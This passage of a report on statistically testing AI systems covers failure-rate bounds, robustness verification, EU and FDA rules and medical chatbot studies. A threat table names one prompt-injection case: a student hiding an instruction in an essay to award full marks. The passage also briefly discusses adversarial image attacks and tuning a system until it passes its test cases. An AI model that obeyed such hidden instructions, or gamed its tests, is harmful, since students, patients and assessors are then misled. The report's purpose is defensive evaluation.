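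Scripts from one school or claims from one benefits office have the same problem. Running a variable system repeatedly on the same case, as Rabanser and colleagues did to measure consistency, does not add independent cases either.

### Why testing cannot establish extremely low failure rates

By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would require about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years for a single copy of the system. Butler and Finelli's 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

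A different statistical approach leads to the same obstacle. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that, for someone with no prior knowledge of a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of running for another million. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing.

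Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause failures most often first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini report that between the 40th and 130th failures of a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Two systems that check each other can do better than one, but assessors can't multiply their failure rates to find how often both fail. Butler and Finelli discuss an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult for everyone. A welfare agency that has two models check each claim should therefore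 measure how often both are wrong on the same claim.

The number of test cases required also depends on the formula. For an automatic braking system with a target of one failure per billion hours at 99% confidence, Levy and Perl suggest calculating the sample size from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. This would require about 2.3 billion billion samples. The zero-failure rule requires 4.6 billion, which is still impractical for most purposes. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic control systems, strongly recommends statistical testing at its highest safety level but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely low failure rates.

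Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. A system that scores welfare claims might qualify, since a computer could score millions of past claims overnight. However, someone must also determine the right answer for each claim. Looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheap computing has made very large simulated tests feasible, so the main limitation becomes how far the method of checking the answers can be trusted. They also reject a single numerical limit for all systems.

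Tests can address most claims about screening, marking and benefits, which concern failure rates between 0.01% and 15%, but not claims that a system will practically never recommend a fatal dose. It is safer to arrange the work so that one software error cannot cause that harm. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry, which Littlewood and Strigini cited in 1993, never credited safety software with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand, so plants that needed a lower probability had to add separate protection.

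### What prior evidence can add

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how the vendor develops its products or how an earlier version performed. Bayesian methods use the test results to update this knowledge. The assessor must first express it as a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate, but few assessors can justify a complete prior.

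Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target ε. The method then uses the least favourable prior that fits this statement. After n independent cases without a failure, the odds that the true rate is below a required limit b are

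θ/(1 − θ) × ((1 − ε)/(1 − b))^n

Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 1% and the target is 0.1%. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the developers met the target needs 83 failure-free cases to become 95% confident that the limit holds. An assessor who starts at 75% needs 204. One who starts at 50% needs 326, which is more than the ordinary rule requires. Prior evidence therefore greatly reduces the testing needed only if it is already strong.

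Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much unstated assumptions can matter. If an assessor treats every possible failure rate as equally likely, 4,602 failure-free cases justify a 99% probability that the next 46 will also succeed. If the assessor describes that prior belief only partially and assumes the least favourable belief that fits the description, the requirement rises to between 39,000 and 47,000 cases, depending on the description. With some prior beliefs, no amount of further testing can support the claim after a single failure.

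A vendor's good development record adds little assurance about its next product. If the vendor's last ten products all met their targets and an assessor knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of 11/12 that the next one will. That leaves a 1/12 chance that it will miss its target, even on the generous assumption that it resembles the earlier products.

Mathematical proof, where it is possible, can reduce testing further. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines proof with sampling. In one of its examples, an automated solver proves that a program cannot fail on inputs below 50. Testers then need to sample only from inputs of 50 or more, which make up about 0.57% of those the program receives. Ruling out an overall failure rate above 0.01% therefore takes about 170 cases instead of 29,956. This works for ordinary code, such as a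 rule that sends every unreadable photograph to a specialist, but seldom for the large neural network that reads the photographs.

### Assumptions that fail in practice

All these calculations assume that the test cases come from the population on which people will use the system. Suppose a retinal tool fails on 0.5% of patients with clear lenses and 5% of those with cataracts. If 2% of test patients have cataracts, the expected failure rate is 0.59%, and a large enough test will probably support a claim that the rate is below 1%. At a clinic where 20% of patients have cataracts, the expected rate is 1.4%. Testing more patients from the original population would only make the estimate of 0.59% more precise.

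Independence can fail in ways that are harder to detect than clustering by clinic. In Salako and Zhao's analysis, an assessor who suspects that successive test outcomes are linked at first becomes more confident as successes accumulate. If the run continues for long enough, the assessor's confidence can start to fall, because unusually easy cases or a checking procedure that misses errors would also produce such a run. An assessor should therefore examine how the cases were selected and checked before accepting a very long run of successes.

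Reusing test cases for tuning removes the guarantee altogether. If a tool fails on 3 of 300 cases and the developers correct those errors, it may pass the same 300 cases without having improved on any others. Choosing the best of many versions has a similar but milder effect. If 20 versions all have a true failure rate of 1% and fail on unrelated cases, the chance that at least one passes a 299-case test is 64%. Real versions share many errors, which lowers this chance, but developers who study the failures can raise it again. Kaur likewise requires a pass to reflect a property of the system, not that the system has "learned to pass".

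The remedy is to keep a set of cases that the developers never see and to use it only once. If the final choice is between three versions fixed in advance, testers can divide the 5% risk among them and require 408 failure-free cases for each. After a failed test, the corrected system needs new cases. A cautious assessor also counts the old failure, because the correction may have failed or introduced a new fault. Under the equal-likelihood prior that Salako and Muhammad describe, one failure roughly doubles the total number of cases required, from 4,602 to 9,229.

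### When the reference standard is wrong

The tests also assume that the reference standard is correct. Imagine that a panel and a tool each decide whether 3,000 photographs show disease. Testers count every disagreement as an error by the tool. If both are wrong about a photograph, they agree and the error stays hidden. If only the panel is wrong, testers record an error that the tool did not make. The apparent number of errors is therefore

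tool errors + panel errors − 2 × photographs on which both are wrong

The panel in this example is wrong about 60 photographs, or 2%.

| | Tool errors | Both wrong | Apparent errors | True error rate | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect tool | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0% | 2.0% |
| Good tool with unrelated errors | 30 | 1 | 88 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Tool that learned the panel's mistakes | 60 | 60 | 0 | 2.0% | 0% |

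The perfect tool would fail a test with a 1% limit, while the tool that copies the panel would appear to meet a 0.1% limit. As with essay markers, a tool could plausibly copy the panel when its training grades came from people with the same habits. A larger test would make both wrong conclusions more convincing.

If senior experts review only the disagreements, they can't find the errors that the tool and the panel share, so they also need to review a random sample of the agreements. For the case in the last row of the table, a random sample of 149 photographs would have a 95% chance of including at least one shared error. The experts will recognise it only if they have better information than the panel, such as a depth scan of the retina. For essays, the exam board must first decide how far a mark can differ from the agreed mark before it counts as a failure.

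### Choosing the test size

1. Take from the written claim what counts as a failure and the limit for each serious kind. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare but catastrophic behaviour.
2. Estimate the true failure rate from earlier data, and choose the confidence level and the chance of passing that a good system should have.
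3. Calculate the number of cases and allowed failures with the exact binomial method, and repeat this for every group that the claim names.
4. Adjust for clustering and prevalence. If each clinic contributes ten people with the disease and the correlation is 0.02, 299 diseased patients become 353. If one person in ten has the disease, the trial must screen about 3,530 people.
5. Estimate how often the reference standard is wrong. If its error rate is close to the limit or above it, improve the standard before collecting more cases.
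6. If the test is too large to afford, narrow the claim, accept a higher limit openly or add a safeguard that catches the failures.
7. Fix the system version and the analysis plan, run the test once on unseen cases, and report every failure and excluded case.

The table shows which claims each test size supports at 95% confidence, if the cases are independent and representative and the reference standard is correct. Detecting a later decline in performance requires a separate calculation.

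| Test size | Claim if there are no failures | Upper limit if there are three failures |
|---|---|---|
| 59 cases | Failure rate below 5% | About 13% |
| 299 cases | Below 1% overall, with no useful limit for small subgroups | 2.6% |
| 299 in each of ten groups (2,990) | Below 1% in every group, as a single claim made only if all ten pass | 2.6% for a group with three failures |
| 528 in each of ten groups (5,280) | Below 1% in each group that passes, with all ten bounds holding jointly | 2.1% for a group with three failures |
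| 2,995 cases | Below 0.1% overall | 0.26% |
| 29,956 cases | Below 0.01% overall | 0.026% |
| About 3 billion hours | Less than one failure per billion hours, which is out of reach for testing before approval | 2.6 per billion hours |

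## Testing robustness to altered and unusual inputs

A retinal tool that makes no errors on 2,995 ordinary photographs may still fail on blurred ones if the test included few of them. Robustness tests deliberately alter inputs or collect unusual ones, then measure how much performance drops. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Lost in Vagueness* first deciding which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. Sensitivity is probably the most important aspect for the retinal tool, because blur does the most harm when it hides disease.

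### Three kinds of threat

| Threat | Retinal tool | Essay marker | Welfare risk score | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random corruption | The patient moves, which blurs the photograph | A student makes typing errors | A clerk misplaces the decimal point in an income | Corrupt ordinary test cases at several levels of severity and measure the loss |
| Deliberate manipulation | A clinic edits images of healthy eyes so that it can bill for treatment | A student hides an instruction to award full marks in the essay | A claimant learns which false answers lower the score | Have skilled testers or a search program look for the most damaging change |
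| Inputs of a kind never seen | The photograph shows a rare disease absent from the training data | A student answers in the form of a short play | A new benefit attracts claimants unlike any in the records | Submit such cases and count how often the system passes them to a person |

Tests of random corruption should use the same cases before and after the change. Suppose the tool finds 360 of 400 people with the disease from sharp photographs, and 340 after testers blur them. Sensitivity has dropped by 5 percentage points. If the tool missed 30 people it had found in the sharp photographs and found 10 it had missed, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 2 to 8 points.

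Random changes are a poor test of deliberate manipulation. If one in a million small changes makes the tool miss the disease, 1,000 random changes have about a 0.1% chance of including such a change. An attacker who can inspect the network can calculate which pixels to alter. Testers should therefore state what they assume an attacker knows and can change. A failed attack is still weak evidence of safety, because a more skilled attacker might succeed.

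For unfamiliar inputs, testers need to measure both how often the system refers unusual cases to a person and how often it needlessly refers ordinary ones, because a tool that referred every case would score perfectly on the first measure. The tests can include only the kinds of unusual case that testers have thought of. Failure at a new hospital is a milder version of this problem, since testers can collect that hospital's ordinary cases.

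### Formal verification

Formal verification aims to prove that no damaging change exists within a chosen region of inputs. For example, the goal might be to prove that a tool gives the same answer for every photograph that differs from a given one by at most ε in each pixel value. A program then proves this, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 neural networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs. One property checked is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards it. Early checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that allows programs 116 seconds for each of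 these problems.

The difficulty comes from the neurons, which compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant. Each neuron is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. For any one combination of on and off neurons, the network is linear and easy to check. But 300 neurons have up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Good programs rule out many combinations at once, but no known method is fast for every network.

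Networks can also encode 3-SAT, a standard family of hard logic puzzles. Solving one means finding true or false values for the variables that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause is a condition such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. A network can represent the whole puzzle with one such neuron per clause, plus some that rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. Proving that no permitted input makes every clause neuron output 0 is the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution.

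A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and hence every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. The search for a counterexample is also in NP, because a counterexample is easy to check. These two facts make the problem NP-complete.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and real networks are often easier to verify. Levy and Perl's claim that formal verification is intractable beyond a few thousand neurons is too strong as a general rule. For image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the team that set the 2026 contest problems left out images that a basic method could already verify. The largest network in the contest, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but its inclusion doesn't mean that programs can prove everything about it. Some VGG-16 problems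 alter a single pixel, while the hardest alter all 150,528 input values. The contest's vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

Verifying part of a larger system is easier. In a contest problem about medical chatbots, a language model turns each question into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. Programs try to prove that the small network gives the same answer as long as each number stays within a set range. The ranges are wide enough to include the lists for reworded versions of the question. Such a proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

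A proof that an answer stays the same doesn't show that the answer is right, and a proof about small pixel changes doesn't cover the image changes caused by a cataract. Many verification programs model the system with exact arithmetic, but the deployed software rounds its numbers, so its results may differ from the proven ones very close to a decision boundary. Verification programs can also have bugs, and Ladner and colleagues include 100 encoded 3-SAT puzzles with known answers to catch them.

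### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works on networks of any size because it needs only their outputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out the standard version in 2019. The system makes many copies of an input, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the commonest answer. Let p_A be a lower limit on the probability of that answer under the noise, and p_B an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up. No change smaller than the certified radius R can then alter the result, where

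R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. If testers know only p_A, they can set p_B to 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.25, and all 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph get the same answer. By the rule of three, the probability of that answer, p_A, is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, so the certified radius R is 0.25 × 2.75, or about 0.69. For an image with 150,528 values, this allows a uniform brightness change of less than half a level on the usual 256-level scale, so making the whole photograph one level brighter would exceed it. With 100,000 copies, R rises only to about 1.0. More noise can increase R, but may also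 hide small signs of disease.

Unlike tests with random corruption, this guarantee covers deliberate changes within the radius. But it applies only to the vote, so a hospital that runs the network once per photograph doesn't get the guarantee.

### RoMA and gRoMA

The certificates that Levy and Perl propose rely on two statistical tools, RoMA for single inputs and gRoMA for whole categories. Both address random corruption and exclude deliberate attacks. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, estimate the failure rate around one input in four steps:

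1. Make about 1,000 randomly altered copies of the input, each within a distance ε of the original.
2. For each copy, record the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check with the Anderson-Darling test whether these scores look normally distributed. If they don't, rescale them with a formula called the Box-Cox transformation and test again. If they fail again, the tool reports no result.
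4. Use the average and standard deviation to calculate what share of a normal curve lies above a threshold, such as 60% confidence.

In one example, the average score was 0.499 and the standard deviation was 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, and about 4% of a normal curve lies beyond it. With a threshold of 0.8, the figure would be about 1 in 6 million, although a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain no score that high. The method's main attraction is that it can estimate how often failures too rare to observe would occur, but these estimates depend entirely on the shape of the curve.

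Fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images produced normal scores before rescaling. With rescaling, the tool returned a result for about 90%. The remaining images may be unusual in ways that matter, so an average that omits them could mislead. A wrong answer with less than 60% confidence also doesn't count as a failure, which makes sense only if the system warns its user when its confidence is low.

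gRoMA repeats the procedure on many inputs from one category and averages the results. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the error in that average. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the probability that their average is off by t or more is at most 2 × exp(−2nt²). For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence,

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) = 3.689 / 0.0002 ≈ 18,400

The 18,400 inputs must all be different, since extra copies of the same photograph don't count. Hoeffding's inequality requires far more inputs than the 299 failure-free cases that rule out a failure rate above 1%, because it doesn't account for how little results vary when failures are rare.

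Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, used only 100 images per category and a margin of five points. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to scores between 0 and 1, gives no guarantee here because its limit on the error probability is above 100%. At 95% confidence, the margin would be about 14 points. The researchers reported error probabilities below 0.16% by assuming that every score lay within five standard deviations of the average. But the inequality needs limits that scores cannot cross, and a standard deviation estimated from 100 images doesn't provide them. If the network always failed on a rare type of image, the scores for those images could lie far outside the assumed range.

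The tool also examines only images that the network classifies correctly before any change. The network in this experiment misclassified 6.3% of ordinary test images, yet its robustness scores ranged from 99.52% to 99.91%, so a buyer would need both the error rate and the robustness scores. The highest score was for aeroplanes, but the choice of images may have raised that score because the researchers used pictures of only one model, the Airbus A320-200.

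### Agreement within 1% and much rarer failures

Levy and Perl write that RoMA's estimates came within 1% of exact values, and conclude that statistical verification can provide the assurance that mission-critical uses demand. The comparison comes from *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), which used an algorithm called Exact Count to calculate the exact values. Exact Count divides the input space into ever smaller parts until each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. It finished on six small artificial networks, but was still running after 24 hours on a seventh and on all five networks from the aviation system ACAS Xu, so there are no exact values to compare for ACAS Xu.

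The six networks failed on between 10.6% and 95% of inputs. For the one that failed least, RoMA estimated 9.64% instead of 10.60%. This is a good result at that level, but an error of one percentage point matters far more when failures are rare, because it could mean an estimate of 0.1% when the true rate is 1.1%. Levy and Perl's example of a certified limit, one failure per billion, is ten million times smaller than one percentage point.

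The comparison doesn't test the tail estimate either. When failures are this common, testers can count them directly, and a count on 10,000 random inputs would come within one percentage point at least 95% of the time. To estimate a rate of one in a billion, RoMA must assume that the scores follow a normal curve out to six standard deviations. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is typically only a little more than three standard deviations above the mean. A sample that passes the Anderson-Darling test shows no clear departure from normality, but this is little evidence about scores twice as far out. Levy and Perl themselves warn that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. A better validation would use networks built to have known failure rates as low as those in the certificates.

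Levy and colleagues also tried the method on two versions of BERT, an older language model with 110 million parameters, that classified sentences as positive or negative. When the researchers replaced single letters to imitate typing errors, the scores failed the normality test even after rescaling, so the formal guarantee did not apply. The estimates were still close to the results of a complete check. From 500 sentences, the researchers estimated that the two models kept the right answer for 94.44% and 93.94% of altered versions. Checking every single-letter change in all 1,821 sentences gave 94.61% and 93.84%.

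When scores aren't normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest choosing a related kind of change for which they are, such as replacing words with similar ones. With these replacements, the scores were normal for 82% of sentences with one model and 75% with the other. But a benefits office can't choose which errors appear in the forms it receives, and a certificate for word replacements would not cover typing errors. It would be better to count failures on a random sample of realistic errors and calculate the exact binomial limit on the failure rate, which doesn't assume normality.

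### Conformal prediction

Levy and Perl also mention conformal prediction as a possible way to avoid the normality assumption. This method lets a system return several answers when it is unsure, and sets how often the right one must be among them.

Suppose an exam board wants the grades that a program returns to include the senior examiner's grade for at least 90% of essays. The board takes 99 marked essays that the program has not trained on and scores each one as one minus the probability that the program gave to the senior examiner's grade. A high score means the program gave that grade a low probability. The board uses the 90th smallest of the 99 scores as a cut-off. For a new essay, the program scores each possible grade in the same way and returns every grade with a score no higher than the cut-off, perhaps "B or C".

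This works if the new essay and the 99 others are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 100 is equally likely. The new essay's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In general, with n marked cases and a tolerated error rate α, the cut-off is the score whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds even for a poor program, but its lists of grades will be longer.

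The 90% is an average over essays and over possible choices of the 99. For any one choice, the true rate could easily be three points higher or lower. The average can also hide large differences between groups. A retinal tool could reach 90% overall with 93% for patients with clear lenses and only 63% for the one in ten with cataracts. The hospital could calculate a separate cut-off for each group if it had enough cases, but each rate would still be an average over the people in that group. The 90% is also not guaranteed among the cases in which the tool returns a single answer, which are the ones a hospital would most like to automate.

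A new camera or exam question can violate exchangeability. The claims that a welfare agency has investigated are not exchangeable with the rest unless the agency chose them at random.

### Whether Article 15 can be tested

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It separately requires protection against attempts to manipulate the systems. Tamponi and colleagues argue that the robustness duty is too vague to guide providers, because it sets no parameters, metrics or acceptable thresholds. One provider might test its essay-marking system with one typing error per page and another with ten per paragraph, and both could call the result "appropriate".

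Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards will solve this. The EU has adopted an international technical report on robustness, but it covers only neural networks and gives just an overview of methods. They propose general standards that set shared terms and principles, and sector standards that identify the relevant risks and tests. Providers would also contribute to a shared collection of methods and benchmarks, which could change faster than a formal standard.

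The Act covers both exam marks and medical scans, so it could hardly prescribe one level of blur. Lawmakers left the detail to harmonised standards. But providers set their own thresholds, so one that chooses an easy test will pass. Tamponi and colleagues are right that without sector standards there is no common minimum. Their argument also counts against relying on RoMA for every sector, since the right test depends on the use, the data and the type of model.

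### Proposed requirements for robustness audits

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, propose 44 requirements for anyone who audits robustness. They drew 43 from 74 earlier studies and added one after a survey of 128 practitioners. Several would help a hospital or exam board that commissions an audit:

- State the system, the behaviour to preserve, the conditions tested, the acceptance rule and what the audit excludes.
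- State what the auditor could inspect, and who selected and paid the auditor.
- Compare results across relevant groups, and check whether a change that improves robustness harms accuracy, fairness or privacy.
- Test each safeguard before and after its introduction, instead of assuming that it works.
- Identify models and services from other companies, and explain how limited access to them weakens the conclusion. This is the requirement that came from the survey.
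- Repeat the assessment after important changes.

A claim that the retinal tool is "robust to poor image quality" would be too vague to meet the first requirement. The provider could instead claim that version 3.2 loses no more than three percentage points of sensitivity at a stated level of blur, when photographs without a result are counted as referrals. The test in the earlier example would not support this claim, because the tool lost five points, with an interval from about two to eight.

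About 81% of the survey's ratings agreed with the proposed requirements, but this is only modest evidence that the requirements work. Of the respondents, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and only about a third had taken part in robustness auditing or assessment. Few people would object to checking data quality, which 87.5% supported. Owotogbe and colleagues have not yet tried the requirements in real audits, and they leave each sector to set its own acceptance thresholds.

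## Testing medical systems built on language models

The retinal tool takes one kind of photograph and answers one question, but a medical chatbot built on a language model has to respond to whatever its users type. If a provider wanted to cover 50 complaints, 10 age and sex groups, 20 common medicines and 5 levels of skill in describing symptoms, it would have 50,000 combinations to test, and 299 cases for each would come to about 15 million. A random sample of real requests could estimate the average failure rate with far fewer cases, but there are no real requests before launch, and the average can be low even when the chatbot fails dangerously often on some combinations.

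One reply from a language model may involve several tasks, such as asking about symptoms, suggesting a diagnosis, calculating a dose and judging urgency. No single sensitivity figure measures performance on all of these tasks, and many requests have several acceptable replies.

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it usually generates words partly at random. Rabanser and colleagues turned this randomness off in the models that allowed it, but results can still vary between runs because of rounding and the load on the supplier's servers.

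A medical system built on a language model can change after it is tested. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the underlying model, the prompts, the guardrails and the user interface among the parts that may change. The underlying model (the foundation model) often belongs to another company, which may update it without asking the device maker. A test result therefore applies only to the configuration tested. A device maker can negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of updates, and can regularly rerun a set of test questions to catch unannounced changes.

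### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper rather than draft or final guidance. The paper proposes no policy and sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications, so a company can't comply with it or cite it as an approval standard. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

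The paper outlines a way to rate risk on two axes. The first is how independently a function acts: it can give information, direct someone towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The second is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection therefore rates as lower risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if software does both with the same supervision.

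According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), adding "talk to your doctor" would not turn an instruction into mere information. The FDA would also consider how a conversation might develop, since a chat that begins with general facts can end with advice to change an insulin dose. Sending everyone to the emergency department would also count as a failure.

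Evaluation before sale would loosely follow the way physicians qualify, with benchmarks in place of exams and clinical confirmation in place of supervised practice. Testers would evaluate the finished product, because a foundation model's own exam score doesn't cover the prompts and safeguards that a device maker adds. Innolitics lists ten benchmark elements in four groups, from which each maker would use those relevant to its device:

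| Group | Examples of what testers would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Whether the device recognises emergencies, stays within its purpose and admits uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Whether it knows current guidelines, asks the right follow-up questions and calculates doses correctly |
| Generalisability | Whether it copes with repeated runs, rewording, dialects and different levels of literacy |
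| Agentic conduct | Whether it notices faulty tools and waits for a person before doing anything irreversible |

Clinical confirmation could take five forms, in rising order of rigour:

1. Run the device on past patients' data.
2. Run it on current cases without showing clinicians the output (shadow deployment).
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its output on real cases.
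5. Conduct a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial.

Not every device would need the last. The first two can show whether an answer was right, but not what a patient or doctor would have done with it.

The FDA also has to decide whom to compare a device with. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two options, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and "a median clinician in practice". The choice could determine whether a device passes. If five clinicians are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, their majority verdict is right 94% of the time. A device that is right 85% of the time would beat the median clinician but fall well short of the panel.

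Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the risk grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing device classes. The law firm thinks formal policy could be months or years away. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a device regulation specialist observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. She argues that the FDA should first explain how makers are to write design requirements for a product whose outputs vary, because acceptance criteria are based on those requirements.

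There are few precedents for authorising such systems. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that used generative AI. Innolitics counts one, a system from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The two sources may be using different definitions, since Innolitics describes the UpDoc system as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol.

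### The responses and the dispute over monitoring

The FDA received more than 500 comments, which RAPS's *GenAI* describes as offering a wide variety of advice. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. These groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

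The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, so that makers and reviewers place similar devices in the same position. It also warns that sharp boundaries would tempt companies to design around a category instead of reducing risk. The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability, and would prefer tests of specific tasks. The objection has some force, because an exam result may not indicate as much about a language model as it does about a doctor, who has also spent years with patients.

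The most important proposal is that the FDA might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if its maker monitors it closely after sale. For this monitoring, the paper suggests repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for declining performance.

Innolitics strongly supports exchanging premarket evidence for monitoring after sale. It argues that a premarket study covers one version and one group of patients, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. It adds that the cost of premarket evidence can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics has an interest in the outcome because it helps companies get such devices through the FDA, but its point that a study covers only one version is sound.

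The main objection to monitoring is that it finds errors after they have reached patients. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day and gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 1,000. If clinicians review a random 200 conversations a week and recognise every dangerous one, they will take about five weeks on average to find the first. By then about 350 people will have received dangerous advice.

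It is also unclear whether the monitoring would happen. In an earlier FDA consultation on the real-world performance of medical AI, industry groups opposed universal requirements for monitoring after sale, according to MedTech Dive. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the publication that monitoring standards are still too loose and that vendors don't always keep their products working well. Lenz points out that FDA guidance already allows data collected after sale to fill some gaps, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this.

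The exchange seems reasonable for functions whose errors are mild and reversible, provided the FDA can enforce the monitoring. It is much harder to justify for a device that tells people with chest pain whether to go to hospital.

### Benchmark scores and results in people's hands

The best evidence that benchmarks can mislead comes from a randomised study led by the University of Oxford. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios in which someone falls ill. Doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the medical conditions that might explain their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control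 group who could use any source they liked, such as a search engine.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | About 47% | No significant difference from the chatbot users |

Participants often left out important details, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations. When a model did mention one, many participants failed to pick it out from the other suggestions.

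The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition about 61% of the time, so a company that tested its chatbot only on them would have greatly overestimated how well it worked with people. Other research has found similar problems with simulated users. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate AI agents, cites a study in which an agent's success rate on shopping tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The study also found that agents did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English.

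The Oxford study's models date from spring 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Its participants were acting out scenarios, and people with real symptoms might describe them more carefully, or less carefully if they were frightened. The study is therefore weak evidence about the error rate of a chatbot sold today, but strong evidence that testing a model alone can't replace testing it with users, because the models' medical knowledge was already good and most of the loss in performance occurred in the conversation.

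Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer product launched that January, on 60 scenarios written by clinicians, varying the details to obtain 960 responses. The product recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but in 52% of the responses to emergency cases it recommended care that was not urgent enough.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues (2026) objected that this test resembled an exam, because it made the product choose from four lettered options and stopped it from asking questions. They tried some of the scenarios on five models from late 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. When they wrote the messages as a patient might and allowed free answers, accuracy rose by about six percentage points, and in one asthma scenario it rose from 48% to 80%. Neither study involved real users, so neither shows whether newer models have closed the gap that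 the Oxford researchers found.

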